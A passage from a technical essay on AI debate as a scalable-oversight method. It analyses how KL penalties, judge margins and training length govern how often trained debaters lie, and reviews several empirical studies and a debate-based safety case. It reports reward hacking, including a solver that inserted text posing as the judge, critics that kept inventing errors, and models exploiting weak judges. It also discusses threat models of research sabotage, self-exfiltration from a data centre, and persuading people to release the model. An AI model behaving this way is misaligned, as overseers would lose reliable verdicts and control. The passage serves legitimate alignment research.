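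These are worst cases, and the lower bound depends on judges constructed to be difficult. The model has no KL penalty, and its two debaters cooperate to learn the truth. But training them as opponents wouldn't avoid the lower bound, because a cooperating pair could copy anything two opponents do. The result is a reason not to assume that a small share of wrong verdicts will cause only a small share of wrong answers during training.

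Opponents can also fail in a way that a cooperating pair would avoid. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question, two answers and two arguments. One argument makes the judge pick the true answer whatever the responder says, and the other lets the responder decide the verdict. The proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it until it loses, then tries another.

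One time in four, the proposer starts with the false answer and the weak argument. If the responder contests it, the proposer loses and moves on, making at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the truth. If the responder gives in, the false answer wins every round, and the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average.

If the responder is judged by its worst-case number of losses, even giving in counts as optimal, because in the worst case it faces an unanswerable argument in every round and every strategy does equally badly. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the responder could have avoided, which makes contesting the right strategy here. As in the earlier example with a solver and a critic, honesty depends on someone choosing to check.

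### How much a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues measured the value of a challenge in experiments where a proposer solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects it. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

The proposer wins if the judge accepts its answer, so its margin for honesty is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of false answers that it accepts. Elasky and colleagues report how both shares changed when the judge saw the critic's opening statement as well as the answer. The difference between the two changes is the change in the margin:

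| Debater and judge | Task | Change in correct answers accepted (points) | Change in false answers accepted (points) | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +1.8 | −35.0 | +0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +12.3 | −20.5 | +0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +33.3 | +8.5 | +0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.9 | +4.5 | −0.04 |
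| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | +3.4 | −0.6 | +0.04 |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. At a temperature of 0.1, an increase of 0.25 divides the odds of lying by about 12, and an increase of 0.37 divides them by about 40.

For the first pair, the margin itself can be estimated. Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1, which combines how well a judge identifies correct answers with how well it identifies false ones. The critic's opening raised the score from 0.66 to 0.85. The debater solves 73.7% of these problems on its own. If the same share of the proposed answers were correct, the scores and the changes in the table imply a margin of roughly 0.3 without the critic and 0.65 with it.

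In the first three pairs, which improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from false ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw the answer alone, but in only 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

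Where the critic helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. This suggests that the critic limits the margin more than the judge does. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion one, the judge's score without a critic rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but its score with the critic's opening stayed at 0.85. A simpler prompt similarly raised the smaller judge's score without a critic to 0.75. So part of the critic's benefit in the table came from making up for a weak judge and an unhelpful prompt.

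Reading the rebuttals as well as the critic's opening made no measurable difference to how well judges did. But these models were not trained on the verdicts, and rebuttals might matter more once debaters learn to exploit a judge who hears only one statement.

All these measurements depend on a reliable answer key. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong after a debate, up from 30% when they saw the answer alone. They traced much of this result to the benchmark, where some tests rejected correct programs and some instructions had more than one reasonable reading. A later automated review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. An experimenter who trusted the key would have counted correct answers as lies that fooled the judge, and taken the resulting margin as strong evidence against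 debate.

### How often models are wrong

The other input to the formula is the reference's own rate of false answers. Elasky and colleagues report how often each debater solves the problems alone, and subtracting from 100% gives a rate of false answers:

| Model | Task | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 38% |
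| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 40% |

If a developer used one of these models as the reference policy for debate training on such problems, this would be the average value of ρ. Elasky and colleagues looked for the hardest problems with reliable answer keys, so the rates on everyday questions are probably much lower.

As with the margin, the debater's rate of lying depends on how the reference's errors are spread across questions, not only on their average. For the first model, with a margin of 0.65 on every question and a temperature of 0.1, the debater lies on only 0.05% of questions if the reference answers each one falsely 26% of the time. If the reference is instead almost always right on 74% of the questions and gives a false answer 99.9% of the time on the rest, the average is the same, but the debater lies 60% of the time on that second group, or about 16% overall. An average solve rate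 can't distinguish these cases, but a developer can by sampling many answers to each question.

Models can also detect some of their own mistakes. In all five pairs, the debater solved between 60% and 74% of the problems but correctly judged between 76% and 91% of proposed answers. A critic built from the same model as the reference can therefore often catch the reference's false answers.

### Whether judges and models fail on the same questions

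Elasky and colleagues come close to measuring both inputs together, since they tested each debater and its judge on the same problems, but they report only averages for each pair of models. The three debaters whose critics helped were wrong 26%, 38% and 40% of the time, and the two whose critics didn't help were wrong 32% and 35% of the time. There is no obvious trend, and a trend would mean little with five pairs that differ in both models and tasks.

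Combining easy and hard questions can even produce a margin where none exists. A judge that ignores the answer and considers only how hard the question seems might accept 95% of answers to easy questions and 30% of answers to hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model is wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Correct answers then come mostly from easy questions and false answers mostly from hard ones, so the judge accepts 76% of correct answers and only 35% of false ones, an apparent margin of 0.41.

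On any single question, though, a true answer and a false one have the same chance of acceptance, so the real margin is zero on every question and the trained debater would lie as often as the reference. Elasky and colleagues' judges were more careful than this, since in the successful pairs they usually checked the critic's claims against the problem, but some of the estimated margin of 0.65 could still come from differences between questions. Carro and colleagues' design avoids this problem because their judges always choose between a true and a false statement about the same thing.

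Judges may do worst where models err most. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic was the same model as the proposer, and it erred mostly by endorsing false answers. If a model gives the same false answer nearly every time, another copy will probably endorse that answer too. A judge who follows the critic then accepts the falsehood, so the margin is small where ρ is large. Training could weaken this link, because a critic rewarded for winning would attack even answers it would otherwise endorse.

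Human judges may differ from AI judges. Before the debates, the 92 human participants in Carro and colleagues' study chose the true statement 41% of the time, while the AI judges in the table above scored between 72% and 93% on statements from the same collection. Carro and colleagues don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen the true statement itself, but it generally outperforms those AI judges on standard benchmarks, so it probably knew most of the answers. If it were wrong 5% of the time, the rate of lying would be 2.4% with a margin of 0.08 and a temperature of 0.1. These questions would then be hard for the judge but easy for the model, like the earlier medical example.

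Without measurements on the same questions, the range of possible outcomes is wide. Suppose one study finds that a model is wrong 5% of the time on half of the questions and 60% of the time on the other half. A second study finds that the judge's margin is 0.4 on half of the questions and zero on the rest. At a temperature of 0.1, both findings are compatible with any of these results:

| Where the judge's margin is zero | Overall rate of lying |
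|---|---|
| On the questions where the model is usually right | 3.8% |
| Equally often on both kinds | 17% |
| On the questions where the model is often wrong | 30% |

To find out which applies, an experimenter would have to sample many answers to each question from the reference, then stage many debates between a true and a false answer to that question. Estimating one question's margin to within 0.05 takes about 400 debates, so 100 questions would take 40,000. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, but from only 200 debates.

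## Whether trained debaters behave as the formula says

Even if an experimenter measured the margin and the reference policy's error rate on every question, the odds formula would describe only the equilibrium. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and may not reach it, and the KL penalty may be weak or absent.

### Stopping before equilibrium

An idealized learner shows what stopping early does. Suppose that at each step it raises or lowers the log-probability of every answer in proportion to how far that answer's net payoff is above or below the average. Let D be how far the log-odds of lying have moved from the reference, logit ε − logit ρ. The judge's margin pushes D down at a constant rate, and the penalty pushes it back up in proportion to the distance it has moved. A learner that starts at the reference therefore reaches, after t steps at learning rate k,

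D = −(m/τ) · (1 − exp(−kτt)).

With enough steps, D settles at −m/τ, which is the odds formula. Without a penalty, D is −kmt and keeps falling. With a margin of 0.25 and a reference that lies 20% of the time, the rates of lying are:

| Training so far (k × t) | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 3 in 100 million | 3 in a trillion |

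A debater trained briefly without a KL penalty can lie 2.0% of the time, the same rate as one trained to convergence with the penalty at a temperature of 0.1. Finding some lies in a trained debater is therefore not evidence that the penalty caused them. Further training would distinguish the two cases, because it reduces lying only in the debater without the penalty.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

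Kenton and colleagues ran their solver-critic experiment at Google DeepMind on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The solver's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon exceeded it.

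On held-out problems, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% when the solver faced the judge without a critic, and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key. Debate's advantage over the lone solver is small and comes from only four debate runs and three runs without a critic. More importantly, after the peak, the lone solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but accuracy under debate stayed near its peak.

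A plateau could mean that the debaters had reached an equilibrium. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Critics seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through and solvers after about 40%, with no clear cycles. But debaters can also stop improving because training is slow to find a better strategy. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic made slow progress, although the same model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when rewarded for that directly.

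It is also unclear whether the odds formula applies to this experiment. The paper describes the training algorithm only as proprietary, and doesn't mention a KL penalty when it describes the rewards and training procedure. If there was one, it was probably weak, because some behaviour changed a lot during training. The lone solver learned to insert text posing as the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. If it did this in one of every thousand answers at the start, the formula would predict such a rise only at a temperature below about 0.11, even if the trick turned a certain loss into a certain win. If the trick raised the chance of winning by 0.3, the temperature would have to be below 0.033.

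The accuracy figures count both lies and problems that the model couldn't solve as errors, so they don't measure the residue directly. At its peak, the debate-trained solver was wrong on 25.3% of the held-out problems. The solver trained on the answer key was still wrong on 22.7%, although false answers earned it nothing, so most of its errors were probably due to inability. The gap of 2.6 percentage points isn't a clean estimate of the residue either, because debate training may have taught the solver less mathematics. It used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver.

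If a debater can't solve a problem, the formula represents this as a reference policy that almost always gives a false answer. An experimenter could isolate the lying that remains because of KL regularization by counting errors only on problems that the reference policy usually solves.

### Critics that win too often

Critics lost reward if their critiques exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that without this limit, accuracy collapsed during training. This may be because a critic who can persuade the judge to reject everything makes true and false answers both lose. The margin in the formula is then zero, and the solver gains nothing by being honest.

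A dishonest critic doesn't always do this much damage. Only the solver's first answer reaches the user, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver still learns to answer correctly. Suppose a critic's false objections lower the judge's acceptance rate for true answers from 90% to 40%, and its acceptance rate for false answers from 50% to 5%. The judge now rejects most true answers, but the margin between the two rates has fallen only from 0.40 to 0.35.

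Something similar may have happened in another team's debate training, which Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent work. The critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, yet the solver's accuracy rose. That team trained a Qwen model on easier problems, most of which it could already solve, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

### A solver told to give false answers

One experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to changing only ρ. They told the solver to work out the correct answer privately and then present a convincing false one. Its accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but rose to a similar peak. By late in training, the solver no longer followed the instruction and just solved the problems.

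In a typical KL penalty, the reference sees the same prompt as the model in training, so the instruction to deceive would raise ρ. Take a problem that the model can solve, with a margin of 0.3, and suppose that the instruction raises the reference's rate of false answers from 5% to 95%. The formula predicts:

| Temperature (τ) | Lying with the ordinary prompt | Lying with the deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
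| 0.1 | 0.26% | 49% |
| 0.03 | 0.0002% | 0.09% |

The gap in accuracy between the two prompts would have been large under a strong penalty and almost zero under a weak one. With these assumed numbers, keeping the gap below two percentage points requires a temperature below about 0.044. The similar peaks therefore suggest that any penalty was weak, unless the reference policy was given a different prompt.

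The experiment also shows that training doesn't remove dishonesty when it is rewarded. In some runs with a weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead the judge. The solver still became about as accurate as in ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing errors because the judge believed it. Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to change.

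### A debate with a KL penalty

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a KL penalty towards the original model. They implemented the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on questions about long reading passages. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these smaller claims to break down further. A stronger AI model checks the last claim.

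Training did not reliably improve either side. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The prover's divergence from its reference barely changed, so Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

A flat divergence could mean that the penalty was too strong. Suppose the reference policy gives two moves equal probability, and one earns 0.6 more than the other. At equilibrium, the divergence would be 0.68 at a temperature of 0.1 but only 0.04 at a temperature of 1. Guan and Hou don't state the weight of their penalty, so this explanation is hard to assess. Uninformative rewards would also keep the divergence flat, and Guan and Hou report that the rewards correlated only weakly with correctness.

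Training may also have been too short. The prover updated once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations, so it had at most about 20 updates. Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, and not just a lack of scale. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, but the larger one needed four days for 120 iterations. The experiment shows that theoretically good incentives don't guarantee learning, but it is weak evidence about where a debate would settle, because the prover changed so little.

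### Which falsehoods training amplifies

The formula says that training starts from an answer's reference probability and amplifies it according to the answer's reward. The idealized learner follows the same formula without a penalty, with 1/(kt) in place of the temperature. An answer's starting probability and reward should therefore together predict whether it becomes more common, even in experiments without a KL penalty.

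In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a prediction of this kind. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some AI judges mark as correct. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to produce each kind at a controlled rate, then trained it with GRPO against one of seven judges. They predicted that the model would first exploit the kind with the highest exposure, which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

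The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all 12, compared with six for the judge's acceptance rate alone and two for the model's starting rate alone. Lyu and colleagues then set up six runs in which the prediction from exposure differed from that of one of the two simpler predictors, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

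How often debaters gave a false answer early in training was a poor guide to how often they gave it later. In several runs, a kind of answer that the judge accepted more often overtook the first exploit. The formula predicts such reversals. For example, if one false answer starts out four times as common as another, but the judge accepts the common one 61% of the time and the rarer one 90% of the time, the rarer one overtakes it once the effective temperature falls below 0.21.

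Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In the first steps of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the model's answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of its answers to easy ones. A worthless answer that wins 60% of the time is therefore a large improvement on hard problems but no improvement on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues separated exploited from unexploited kinds even better when they replaced exposure with a score based on how much more often the judge accepted the worthless answer than the model's usual answers.

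The runs also showed that training can reinforce only what the model produces, a limit the formula ignores. Before fine-tuning, 19 of 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds, and models without the added examples never exploited their judge within 300 steps. In one run, the kind with the higher acceptance rate disappeared from the model's outputs before it could overtake the first exploit. At equilibrium, a persuasive lie can become common even if the reference produces it only once in a billion answers, but each run sampled only 76,800. A real debater may therefore be more honest than the formula predicts because it never produces its most persuasive lies during training.

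#### When judges fail at different rates

The quality of the judge also affected how far training went wrong in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. In that study, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. For the smaller model, the results after 150 steps with two of the judges were:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Model's accuracy, before and after |
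|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The "after" figures for wrong answers are averages over the last 50 steps. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). It is still unclear what determines how quickly exploitation begins, and a blind test of predictors on three new judges was inconclusive.

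Even the weakest judges favoured correct answers on average at the start, so a calculation from the average margin would have predicted rising accuracy. Instead, training produced fluent wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This fits the earlier result that a few persuasive falsehoods can matter more than the average falsehood.

Wang trained models without a KL penalty but measured how far they drifted, which suggests roughly how strong a penalty would have to be to matter. Once exploitation was well under way, the divergence per answer was between 5.0 and 7.3 for the smaller model with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and between 13.5 and 15.8 for the larger model with a 7-billion-parameter judge. At a temperature of 0.1, the penalty for a divergence of 15 would be 1.5, more than the largest possible reward, so an optimal policy would never drift that far. At 0.001, the penalty would be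 only 0.015. A penalized model might still find a way to exploit the judge with less drift.

A judge's overall agreement with a better judge is an even less reliable guide to how well training against it will work. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks, with AI judges scoring responses against a list of criteria. On the hard medical tasks, the judges Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with stronger reference judges. Training against Gemma produced one of the best results, but training against Qwen3 8B left models worse than before.

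Plesner and colleagues point out that their agreement measure uses a fixed set of responses, whereas training depends on reward differences between responses to the same prompt and changes the responses over time. The formula depends on the same reward differences. They did not study which errors caused the failures. Like Lyu and colleagues and Wang, they used no effective KL penalty, so the three studies can support the roles of reward and starting probability in the formula, but not the role of the temperature. None of the three studies included a critic.

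### A direct test

An experimenter could test the whole formula by training debaters from the same reference at several temperatures, then plotting logit ε − logit ρ against m/τ, with one point for each question at each temperature. If the formula holds, all the points should lie on a single line through the origin with a slope of −1. For a question with a margin of 0.25 and a reference that lies 20% of the time, the predictions are:

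| Temperature (τ) | m/τ | Predicted change in log-odds | Predicted rate of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 5 | −5 | 0.17% |

The questions should have known answers that the reference policy usually gets right, so that honest mistakes aren't counted as lies. Having the solver give a short answer without written reasoning would help, because a penalty on the reasoning would change the effective margin. The experimenter should measure the margin at each temperature against the critic trained at that temperature, since critics trained at different temperatures may search for flaws at different rates.

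A slope shallower than −1 would suggest that training stopped too early. For the idealized learner, the slope is −(1 − exp(−kτt)), which is −0.63 when kτt is 1 and −0.95 when it is 3. If the penalty had hardly any effect, each temperature would give its own line, and the lines would merge when plotted against m instead of m/τ. Errors in measuring the margin would also flatten the slope, especially at low temperatures. An error of 0.05 in m changes m/τ by 0.25 at a temperature of 0.2 and by 1 at a temperature of 0.05.

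Points could also scatter because a network uses the same parameters for every question. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the lone solver's ability to persuade the judge transferred to new problems better than the mathematical skill learned from the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A debater might therefore learn a trick on questions with a negative margin and use it on questions where the formula predicts honesty.

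A second experiment could start from a model that is more honest than the predicted equilibrium, while still measuring the penalty from the original reference. The formula predicts that this model would lie more as training continued, until it lied as often as the others. Where the judge favours the truth, a learner without the penalty has no incentive to lie more, so a rise in lying would be strong evidence that the penalty sustains some of it.

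### Estimating rare lies

Both experiments require estimates of how often a debater lies, and counting lies in a sample becomes expensive when they are rare. If the true rate is ε, an experimenter needs about 3/ε samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one lie. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100/ε:

| Rate of lying | Samples to see one lie (95% chance) | Samples for a 10% standard error |
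|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 4,900 |
| 0.17% | 1,800 | 59,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

These numbers apply to each question at each temperature. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples from each fine-tuned model to measure its starting rates. Finding no cases in 4,000 samples would show only that the rate is probably below 0.075%.

For short answers, the experimenter can add up the probabilities of the false answers instead of counting them, because the model's token probabilities give the exact probability of any answer. On a yes-or-no question, this takes one calculation per model, and a rate of one in a billion is as easy to measure as one of 10%. The experimenter has to include every common phrasing or restrict the model to a fixed set of answers.

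If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of a false answer depends on the reasoning, so the experimenter has to average over many samples of reasoning. The experimenter can also use importance sampling, which draws answers from a model that lies more often, such as the reference, and reweights them to correct for the difference. If the reference lies 20% of the time, 500 samples from it contain about 100 false answers. To estimate how often the trained debater lies, the experimenter weights each false answer by its probability under the trained debater divided by its probability under the reference, adds up the weights and divides by 500.

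Importance sampling works well when the weights are similar, as they would be if the formula held and all the lies were equally persuasive, but badly when a few rare lies account for most of the total. In the earlier example with crude and persuasive falsehoods, the persuasive one supplied most of the lies after training, but only about five of 500 samples from the reference would contain it. Long reasoning makes the weights vary even more. At a divergence of 15, as in some of Wang's runs, the trained model is about three million times as likely as the reference to produce a typical one of its own answers, so samples from the reference would almost never resemble what the trained model writes.

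## How much residual lying oversight can tolerate

Whether a lying rate of 0.1% matters depends on what the system does and what happens when it is wrong. Buhl and colleagues describe a setting where a small rate could be acceptable. Their safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use) concerns an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The main danger they examine is that the agent sabotages this research, for example by reporting false results.

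The agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, it runs experiments for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and it sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, its error rate stays below a somewhat looser limit, ε.
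4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

None of these claims requires perfect honesty. The third relies on continuing debate training during deployment, with regular updates to the model and a debate about every answer and action. The fourth assumes low stakes, meaning a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

Buhl and colleagues also assume that the agent isn't extremely superhuman, and that it doesn't deliberately avoid well-rewarded strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. They don't yet know how to guarantee the second assumption, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument.

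### Meeting the limit without pure honesty

A KL-regularized debater can satisfy the second claim if the judge's margin m is large enough relative to the temperature τ. If the limit on lying is 1% and the reference policy lies 20% of the time, the odds formula requires m/τ to be at least 3.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the judge would have to pick the truth in 82% of disagreements.

The earlier result of Jacob and colleagues suggests that the penalty is also compatible with the first claim. Switching to full honesty can raise a debater's chance of winning by at most τ · log(1/(1 − ρ)), which is a tighter limit than theirs. If the gain were larger, it would outweigh the extra penalty and the debater would already have switched. With a reference that lies 20% of the time (ρ = 0.2) and a temperature of τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.022.

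Even this tighter limit doesn't guarantee that lying is rare. In the symmetric game, a debater who stays within the limit lies at most 9% of the time when the margin is 0.25, but could lie every time when the margin is 0.022. The second claim therefore holds only if the debate protocol rewards honesty enough.

### Prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues had a particular protocol in mind, the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It works as follows:

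1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover's small initial reward is larger, on average, when the estimator finds its answer likelier.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original question. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
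4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Because the rewards grow at each level, an estimator that gives false probabilities early on will later lose more than it gained, either when it has to contradict itself or when the human judges the last claim.

The protocol is designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. In the original form of debate, the opponent would have to find the false one. In this protocol, the estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one to pursue, where the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates the same way again, the next error is at most 0.01, so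 the prover gains almost nothing.

The guarantee needs two assumptions. The first, provability, is that the prover has an available strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim in its argument. The second, stability, is that errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most σx, for some fixed number σ. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this number ρ, the symbol used above for the reference's falsehoods.) In the earlier example, where the claim is that most papers support a view and two-thirds of them do, σ is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all be correct, σ is 10.

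Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if both assumptions hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε at an approximate equilibrium. Here ε is the theorem's tolerance, which is separate from the probability of lying that remains under a KL penalty and from the deployment limit in the safety case. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the theorem allows wrong answers on up to 0.5% of questions. Of the five ε's, two cover questions where the assumptions fail, one covers the estimator's limited computing power, and two cover the players' distance from an exact equilibrium.

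The result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. The probability is over questions drawn from the training distribution, not over repeated attempts at one question, so the prover could get the same few questions wrong every time. The 2026 revision redefines stability to fix an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

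The theorem doesn't include a KL penalty, and adding one could matter a lot because the protocol's reward for honesty is small. With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/σ^(d+1), while one that always lies can be held to almost nothing. If the difference were the margin on every question and the estimator had no penalty, the odds formula would give these results for σ = 4 and a reference that lies 20% of the time:

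| Levels (d) | Margin, in units of reward | Rate of lying at τ = 0.1 | Temperature needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 11.8% | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 19.4% | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | almost 20% | 0.00008 |

A temperature that works well when the reward is a chance of winning would leave this prover lying nearly as often as its reference policy. This may be another reason Guan and Hou's prover barely changed. A developer could correct for this by multiplying all the rewards by a constant or, equivalently, dividing the temperature by it, but would have to know roughly how deep and how stable the arguments are.

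### What an average permits

A low rate of lying can still produce many lies. If a debater lies on each question independently with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one lie in 1,000 questions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over a million questions, the debater would tell about 1,000 lies. Keeping the chance of any lie in 1,000 questions below 1% requires a rate of about one in 100,000.

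This improvement is easy to get on questions with a large margin. With a margin of 0.25 and a reference that lies 20% of the time, it requires lowering the temperature from about 0.045 to 0.025. Hard-to-judge questions are the obstacle, and an average can hide how often a debater lies on them. In the earlier population, a debater lied on 5.8% of questions overall but 29% of the hard ones. The theorem's 0.5% could likewise come entirely from one small class of questions that the prover always gets wrong.

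Users may ask about such a class far more often than training did. Suppose a debater lies 10% of the time on a class that makes up 1% of training questions, and never lies otherwise. It lies on only 0.1% of training questions overall, but an adversary who asks it 50 questions from that class has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one false answer. Continued training can correct a debater that has drifted from equilibrium, but if the debater lies on 10% of these questions at the equilibrium itself, more training will keep it there.

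Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on total harm that shows how the harm from a persistent error rate accumulates. One part comes from the delay between updates and grows with the square root of the number of decisions. The other comes from errors at equilibrium and grows in direct proportion to that number. Going from 10,000 decisions to a million multiplies the first part by 10 and the second by 100.

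#### Independent and correlated errors

Buhl and colleagues argue that successful sabotage would take a minimum number of bad actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. If instead 10% of actions are bad in 1% of runs and none are bad in the rest, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of sabotage is about 1%.

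But correlation lowers the chance of at least one error from 63% to 1%. Correlated errors are therefore less dangerous than independent ones when a single bad action is enough to cause harm, but more dangerous when harm takes several.

Residual lying produces some random errors and some systematic ones. A debater that samples each answer separately chooses independently each time, but it has a high chance of lying on every question where the judge has the same blind spot. An agent's later actions also depend on its earlier ones, so one lie can lead to others. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. To be cautious, they assume that the agent would use every remaining error in the most harmful way possible. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from building up across runs, but they acknowledge that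 copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

#### Errors that nobody can undo

A developer who finds a false result in a paper can withdraw it and retrain the agent. But if the agent copies itself out of the data centre, retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that their case fails in such high-stakes settings. The third claim fails because developers can't rely on correcting the agent after it errs, and the fourth because a few errors can be disastrous.

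They also offer two reasons for hope. Developers could hold debates about many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. People may also make fewer mistakes when judging severe errors, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be harmless. The second idea is a conjecture and fits poorly with the cautious assumption that the agent fully exploits each error.

Even the low-stakes setting is open to doubt. In comments on a forum version of the UK AI Security Institute's safety case, one critic expected the debaters to persuade people to let them out. An author replied that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the argument. Another critic doubted that debate could give worst-case guarantees, partly because it would require ruling out every strategy a model might deliberately leave unexplored. The critic thought this nearly as hard as alignment itself.

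### Voting and abstaining

If the debater usually tells the truth, a majority vote among three independent answers can prevent many of these errors. With a lying rate of 0.1%, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the chance of at least one false answer in 1,000 questions falls from 63% to 0.3%.

A stricter rule is to answer only when all the samples agree and otherwise to abstain. The table compares a vote among 11 samples with a rule that requires five samples to be unanimous:

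| Rate of lying per sample | Majority of 11 is false | Questions answered under the unanimity rule | False share of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 59% | 0.002% |
| 29% | 6.7% | 18% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 75% | 9% | 88% |

Voting backfires in the last row because the lie is the more likely answer. Abstaining greatly reduces the number of false answers in that row, but most of the remaining answers are false, and their unanimity could give users unwarranted confidence.

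Both rules work best on short answers. For the agent's papers, the safety case uses a different check. A separately trained version of the model debates each paper several times, and developers use the paper only if the judge finds it true every time. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all ten of ten debates would miss it about once in 1,000 times. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. However, if the judge had a blind spot that covered the flaw, a flawed paper could pass ten debates as easily as one.

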